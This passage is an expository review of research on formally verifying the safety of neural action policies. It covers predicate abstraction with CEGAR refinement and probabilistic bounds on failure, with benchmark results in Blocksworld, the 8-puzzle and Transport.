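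Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid this explosion by writing a separate condition for each operator. Each condition requires that either the output of l is greater than that of l′ or one of that operator's constraints is false. The example then needs only 15 conditions with four alternatives each, which together are equivalent to the original condition.

Two more techniques remove alternatives that the current abstract state A already decides. If an operator's guard fails everywhere in A, its condition holds and the formula can omit it. The solver also uses the bounds on each variable to check individual constraints. For example, if x ≥ 3 and y ≤ 2 throughout A, then x − y is at least 1, so "decrease" is always applicable and the formula can omit the alternative x < y. A fourth technique reuses auxiliary variables within Marabou, but it made little difference.

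The 2024 version also stops a run when it reaches the goal. The policy must therefore not enter an unsafe state before it reaches the goal, which Vinzent and Hoffmann call a reach-avoid property. To encode it, they add "not at the goal" to the unsafety condition and to every guard.

They tested the new version on 27 policies, including some for 4 blocks, with automatically generated predicates and the same time and memory limits as in 2022.

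| Definition of safety and method | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original definition | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Filtering and reach-avoid, direct encoding | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Filtering and reach-avoid, all enhancements | 8 | 10 | 9 |

For the cost-ignoring policy with 4 blocks and 16 neurons per layer, the enhancements cut the runtime from 8,550 seconds to 17, compared with 5 seconds under the original definition. Filtering is still slow on larger Blocksworld instances. With 6 blocks and the same network size, verification took 22,756 seconds with filtering and 98 without it. All nine undecided policies are from Blocksworld.

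In the 8-puzzle, the cost-ignoring policy with 32 neurons per layer was safe under the original definition but unsafe with filtering, so its safety had depended on stalling. All six 8-puzzle policies were unsafe with filtering. Some of the 4,839 start states from 2022 may therefore have been safe only because the policy got stuck. However, the group had trained these policies without filtering, and policies trained with it might do better. In Blocksworld and Transport, filtering changed no verdicts in the cases where verification reached one both with and without it. Stopping at the goal changed no verdicts either.

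Despite its name, the reach-avoid property does not require a policy to reach the goal. Filtering prevents a truck from getting stuck on an impossible action, but a policy that drives it back and forth forever on the near side of the bridge still counts as safe. Vinzent and Hoffmann leave it to future work to prove that a policy eventually reaches its goal.

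## Finding the predicates automatically and bounding the probability of failure

The hand-made predicates of 2022 worked well only in sets of certain sizes, which nobody could know in advance. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automate the choice with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an established technique in model checking. CEGAR starts without predicates and in each round searches the abstraction for an unsafe path. If there is none, the policy is safe. Otherwise, CEGAR checks whether a real run follows the path. If one does, the policy is unsafe. If none does, the path is spurious, and CEGAR adds predicates and starts the next round.

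In the x, y example, the small network selects "decrease" only if x is greater than y. Without predicates, all 36 states form a single abstract state. This state contains both start states (x ≥ y) and unsafe states (x < y), so it is an unsafe path with no steps. But no concrete state satisfies both conditions, so the path is spurious, and CEGAR adds the predicate x < y. In the second round, this predicate is enough to prove the policy safe.

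### Two reasons for a spurious path

An unsafe abstract path can be spurious for two reasons. Either the system cannot execute the path's sequence of operators from a start state to an unsafe state, or it can, but the policy selects a different action along the way. Only the first problem occurs in classical predicate abstraction.

The algorithm checks the system first, because these queries contain no network. It uses Z3 to check whether the first operator can be executed from some start state in the path's first abstract state, then whether the first two operators can be executed in sequence, and so on. If the answer is no at some point, the constraint that cannot hold there is either the guard of the next operator or, at the end of the path, the unsafety condition.

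CEGAR then adds this constraint and its weakest preconditions as predicates. The weakest precondition of a constraint is the condition that must hold before an update for the constraint to hold after it. For the updates used here, it can be computed by substitution. For example, x < y holds after x := x − 1 exactly if x − 1 < y held before, and it holds after two such updates exactly if x − 2 < y held at the start. With these predicates, the constraint will hold at the end of the sequence either for all states in an abstract state or for none of them.

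If the system can execute the whole sequence, Z3 returns a concrete path, and the algorithm runs the network on each state on the path. If the policy always selects the same label as the path, the path is a real unsafe run. Otherwise, CEGAR refines the abstraction at the first state where the policy selects a different label.

The exact predicate for this purpose would be "the policy selects label l". Vinzent and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), an earlier workshop version, decide against it because each such predicate would put another copy of the network into the transition tests. They use thresholds on single variables instead, which only approximate the boundary between the policy's decisions. There are two rules for choosing them:

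- Concretization exclusion separates s from every other state.
- Witness splitting separates s from one state, the witness. This is a state in the same abstract state where the policy does select the required label. The transition test found it when it added the abstract transition.

The x, y example needs no refinement of this kind, but its variables can illustrate the rules. Suppose s has x = 2 and y = 2, and the witness has x = 4 and y = 2. Concretization exclusion adds x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3, and s is the only state in which all four are false. Witness splitting adds only x < 4, because the two states have the same y. Both rules also add weakest preconditions, so if one "decrease" led to s, witness splitting adds x < 5 as well. The threshold at 4 is a guess, so if the policy changes its decision between x = 2 and x = 3, a later round may have to split again.

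### Why one concrete path per round is enough

Checking a single concrete path can miss a violation, because the policy may depart from the operator sequence from one start state but follow it to the end from another. To rule this out, the solver would need a formula with one copy of the network per step, and such formulas make bounded model checking slow.

CEGAR omits this query and is still complete, meaning that it reaches a correct verdict after finitely many rounds. A missed violation cannot lead to a false proof of safety, because a real unsafe run produces an unsafe path in every abstraction. Each refinement separates at least two concrete states that had shared an abstract state. Since the number of states is finite, refinement must eventually end. The benchmarks have far too many states to separate them all, so in practice the method depends on finding a useful abstraction much earlier.

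Two enhancements make the rounds shorter. The 2022 algorithm built the entire reachable abstraction, but CEGAR can stop each round as soon as it finds one unsafe path. A greedy search therefore first expands the abstract states that seem closest to unsafe states, estimating the distance by counting the predicates whose truth values differ from those that the unsafety condition implies. Only the last round of a safety proof has to explore the entire reachable abstraction.

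The other enhancement reuses results from earlier rounds. If there was no transition between two abstract states, there is none between their parts after a split. If there was a transition and its witness still connects the two parts being checked, the algorithm doesn't need to query the solver again.

### Results on 27 policies

Vinzent and colleagues ran CEGAR on the 2022 benchmarks with the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. They left out Racetrack, which explicit enumeration already handles. With witness splitting, CEGAR proved 14 of the 27 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 unresolved, all with 32 or 64 neurons per hidden layer.

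The hardest proof, for the cost-ignoring 8-puzzle policy with 64 neurons per layer, took 42,286 seconds (about 11.7 hours), 66 rounds and 128 predicates. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, with this proof and another 8-puzzle proof as exceptions.

Concretization exclusion solved three fewer instances. It was faster on 11, mostly easy ones, where adding many predicates at once does little harm. Heuristic search had a larger effect. Without it, witness splitting solved seven fewer instances. For one policy with 8 blocks, heuristic search cut the time to find a violation from 28,757 seconds to 169. Reusing earlier results usually saved little.

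The group also compared CEGAR with the model checker nuXmv. As nuXmv has no built-in support for neural networks, they encoded each policy as ordinary constraints. They tried six of its algorithms, five of which can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe. On the six unsafe policies, the result was mixed:

| Unsafe policy (neurons per layer) | Steps to violation | CEGAR, seconds | Fastest nuXmv algorithm, seconds |
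|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring (16) | 2 | 281 | 17 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware (16) | 4 | 8,039 | 811 |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware (16) | 2 | 169 | 8 |
| Transport (16) | 1 | 1.3 | 246 |
| Transport (32) | 1 | 64 | 1,500 |
| Transport (64) | 1 | 1.4 | 16 |

All these violations are at most four steps long, which suits bounded model checking. CEGAR is also compared with a general-purpose tool, on an encoding that tool was not designed for. The comparison is good evidence that safety proofs need a solver specialised in networks, but it doesn't show how CEGAR performs against another method built for neural policies.

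In most benchmarks, the system caused most of the spurious paths, as expected when the search starts without predicates and must first learn the basic rules of the domain. In Transport, however, 20 of the 22 rounds for the policy with 32 neurons per layer refined the abstraction because of the policy's decisions. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that CEGAR needed these rounds to find the right start state for a one-step violation.

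### Choosing predicates from the policy's decisions

Witness splitting adds a threshold for every variable in which s and the witness differ, even if the network's decision doesn't depend on that variable. The group tried to be more selective in work with two researchers from Stanford University. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), Vinzent, Wu and colleagues adapt VeriX, a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers.

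The procedure starts at the witness and goes through the variables one at a time. For each, Marabou checks whether the decision stays the same when this variable and those already judged irrelevant move any distance up to a given fraction of the way towards s. If it does, the variable is irrelevant; otherwise, it is relevant and stays fixed at its value in the witness. A binary search finds the smallest fraction at which at least one variable is relevant, and CEGAR then splits only on the relevant variables. The group also tried placing the split thresholds at the witness, halfway between the witness and s, or at the fraction from the binary search.

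They compared seven configurations on 18 policies, with ten random seeds each. The baseline configuration picked both the variables and the thresholds at random. Sixteen of the policies were solved by at least one configuration. The VeriX-based configurations had the best average time on seven of these, and the configurations that split on all variables were fastest on average on five. On nine policies, the runtimes of all configurations, including the random one, were of the same order of magnitude as the best. Runtimes also varied widely between seeds.

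The selection made each policy refinement smaller, but other refinements offset the reduction. For the smallest cost-ignoring policy with 8 blocks, policy refinements added 11 predicates on average instead of 27, but the number of rounds rose from 36 to 52, and the final set had 62 predicates either way. Vinzent and colleagues call the results "highly inconclusive" and suspect that the benchmarks are too small to show a benefit. Splitting directly at the witness, as the original method does, was the most reliable choice of threshold.

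### When actions fail at random

A worst-case verdict gives little information about systems in which actions fail at random, because some unlucky sequence of outcomes often leads to an unsafe state whichever actions the policy chooses.

In the 2026 paper, Vinzent and colleagues therefore give each operator a probability distribution over several updates. A "decelerate" operator might lower the truck's speed with probability 0.9 and change nothing with probability 0.1. Several applicable operators can still share the label that the policy selects, and the model assigns no probabilities to the choice among them. The paper represents this choice by an adversary, a function that picks one of these operators in each state. Once the policy, the adversary and the start state are fixed, only the updates are random, so the run has a definite probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

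The safety property now has a third part, an upper bound p_u on the probability of failure. The policy is unsafe if this probability exceeds p_u for some start state and some adversary. With p_u = 0, the definition is the same as before. The start state is still the worst case, so a failure probability of 0.4 means that the policy fails in 40 per cent of runs from that state under the worst adversary. It may fail much less often from other start states.

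With a modest change to the abstraction, each abstract transition leads to a distribution over abstract states. The transition test now checks for one concrete state whose outcomes match that whole distribution. This takes little extra time because operators usually have few outcomes. The maximum failure probability in the abstraction is never lower than the real maximum, so the policy is safe if the abstract maximum is at most p_u.

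### Counterexamples with many paths

Refinement is much harder than before. A single unsafe path may have a probability of only 0.03, so a violation of p_u usually consists of many paths whose probabilities add up to more than p_u. These paths must all begin in the same concrete state, because a run has only one start state.

Suppose the bound p_u is 0.5 and the abstraction contains two unsafe paths from the same abstract start state, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. Their combined probability of 0.7 exceeds this bound. But suppose real runs can follow the first path only from a start state with x = 1 and the second only from a start state with x = 3. Then neither start state has a failure probability above 0.5 from these paths, so the counterexample is spurious even though each path is real. CEGAR then adds the predicate x ≤ 1, which separates the two start states.

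Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, in *Probabilistic CEGAR* (2008), had developed such an analysis for systems without a neural policy. The extended version works as follows:

1. Collect unsafe abstract paths, the most probable first, until their total probability exceeds p_u. If the system cannot follow one of them, refine the abstraction.
2. Find the start state from which the system can follow the paths with the largest total probability, still ignoring the network. If this total is at most p_u, collect more paths, or refine if the missing paths could not make up the difference.
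3. Bring in the network, and check whether the policy follows each of the paths chosen in step 2 and whether it follows them all from one common start state. If so, the policy is unsafe. If not, refine.

Step 2 uses a MaxSMT solver, which looks for a solution that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied constraints. An exact version of step 3 would need a MaxSMT solver that also handles neural networks, and support for that is limited. The algorithm therefore tests only the set of paths from step 2, although another set might pass the test. As in the non-probabilistic version, this can delay the discovery of a violation but doesn't make the verdict wrong, and refinement still ends after finitely many rounds.

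### Narrowing the bounds

Engineers may not know which p_u to check, so the incremental version of the algorithm searches for the maximum failure probability, starting from the bounds 0 and 1. The upper bound comes from the abstraction and can fall as refinement removes spurious behaviour. The lower bound comes from sets of paths that the policy can actually follow from one start state.

The algorithm begins with p_u = 0. When it confirms a violation, it raises the lower bound, increases p_u in steps of 0.05 and continues to collect paths. When the abstraction proves the policy safe for the current p_u, the algorithm decreases p_u. When a counterexample is spurious, it refines the abstraction and keeps all the predicates. It stops once the bounds are at most 0.05 apart. If time runs out first, the bounds found so far are still valid.

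Checking one bound directly can be faster than the incremental search. For a cost-aware policy with 4 blocks, the direct check took 399 seconds to prove that the failure probability is at most 0.5, while the incremental search took 1,145 seconds. With applicability filtering, however, the direct check timed out on this policy, while the incremental search proved the bound in 2,056 seconds.

### Results with probabilities

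The group made random events in the benchmarks relevant to safety. Blocks can drop onto the table, tiles can slip into an unsafe position, and a truck that loads more than one package may drop one. They tested 32 combinations of benchmark, policy and filtering, again with 12 hours and 4 GB each. The lower bound on the probability of failure reached at least 0.1 in all 32, so the old worst-case analysis could only have shown these policies to be unsafe.

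The incremental search finished on 16 of the 32 instances. In ten of these, the policy fails with a probability above 0.95 from some start state. The other six have more informative bounds, all without applicability filtering:

| Policy (neurons per layer) | Maximum failure probability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring (16) | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring (32) | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 |
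| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring (64) | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware (16) | 0.34 to 0.36 | 44 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware (32) | 0.27 to 0.28 | 1,145 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring (32) | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |

These bounds can rank policies that receive the same yes-or-no verdict. Among the cost-ignoring policies for 4 blocks, the largest network is less than half as likely to fail as the smallest, though its analysis took about 400 times as long.

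Of the 16 unfinished instances, five have bounds less than 0.3 apart. For ten others, including all four Transport instances, the bounds stayed at 0.1 and 1, so the policy could fail in anywhere from a tenth of runs to all of them.

The general-purpose probabilistic model checkers did far worse. The group encoded the networks for Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET, and only Storm solved anything. It solved one instance, with 6 blocks, in 180 seconds, while the incremental search took 79 seconds.

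### Too many paths

Counterexample analysis took more than half of the runtime on six instances, five of which timed out. The main cause is the number of paths, which the algorithm lists one by one. If each path has a probability of 0.00001, it takes more than 10,000 of them to exceed a bound of 0.1. In the workshop version of the paper, Vinzent and colleagues report that the largest set contained 420,997 paths. In that run, on a policy for 6 blocks, the analysis took almost all of the 12 hours. The algorithm has a cut-off for improbable paths, but it applies only once the total probability exceeds p_u, and these sets grew large before that point.

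Applicability filtering adds to the problem. Nine of the 13 instances with filtering timed out, compared with seven of the 19 without it. Filtering complicates every query that involves the network and tends to produce counterexamples with many improbable paths, perhaps because runs no longer end when the policy picks an impossible action. For the smallest cost-ignoring policy with 4 blocks, the search needed at most 75 paths at a time without filtering and finished in 18 seconds. With filtering, it collected 74,220 paths and ran out of time with bounds of 0.41 and 0.65.

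The path sets didn't cause every timeout. In Transport they never contained more than two paths, and counterexample analysis took at most 21 per cent of the time. Most of the 12 hours went into building and searching the abstraction. Vinzent and colleagues suggest storing path sets more compactly as future work, and this would help in Blocksworld but probably not in Transport.
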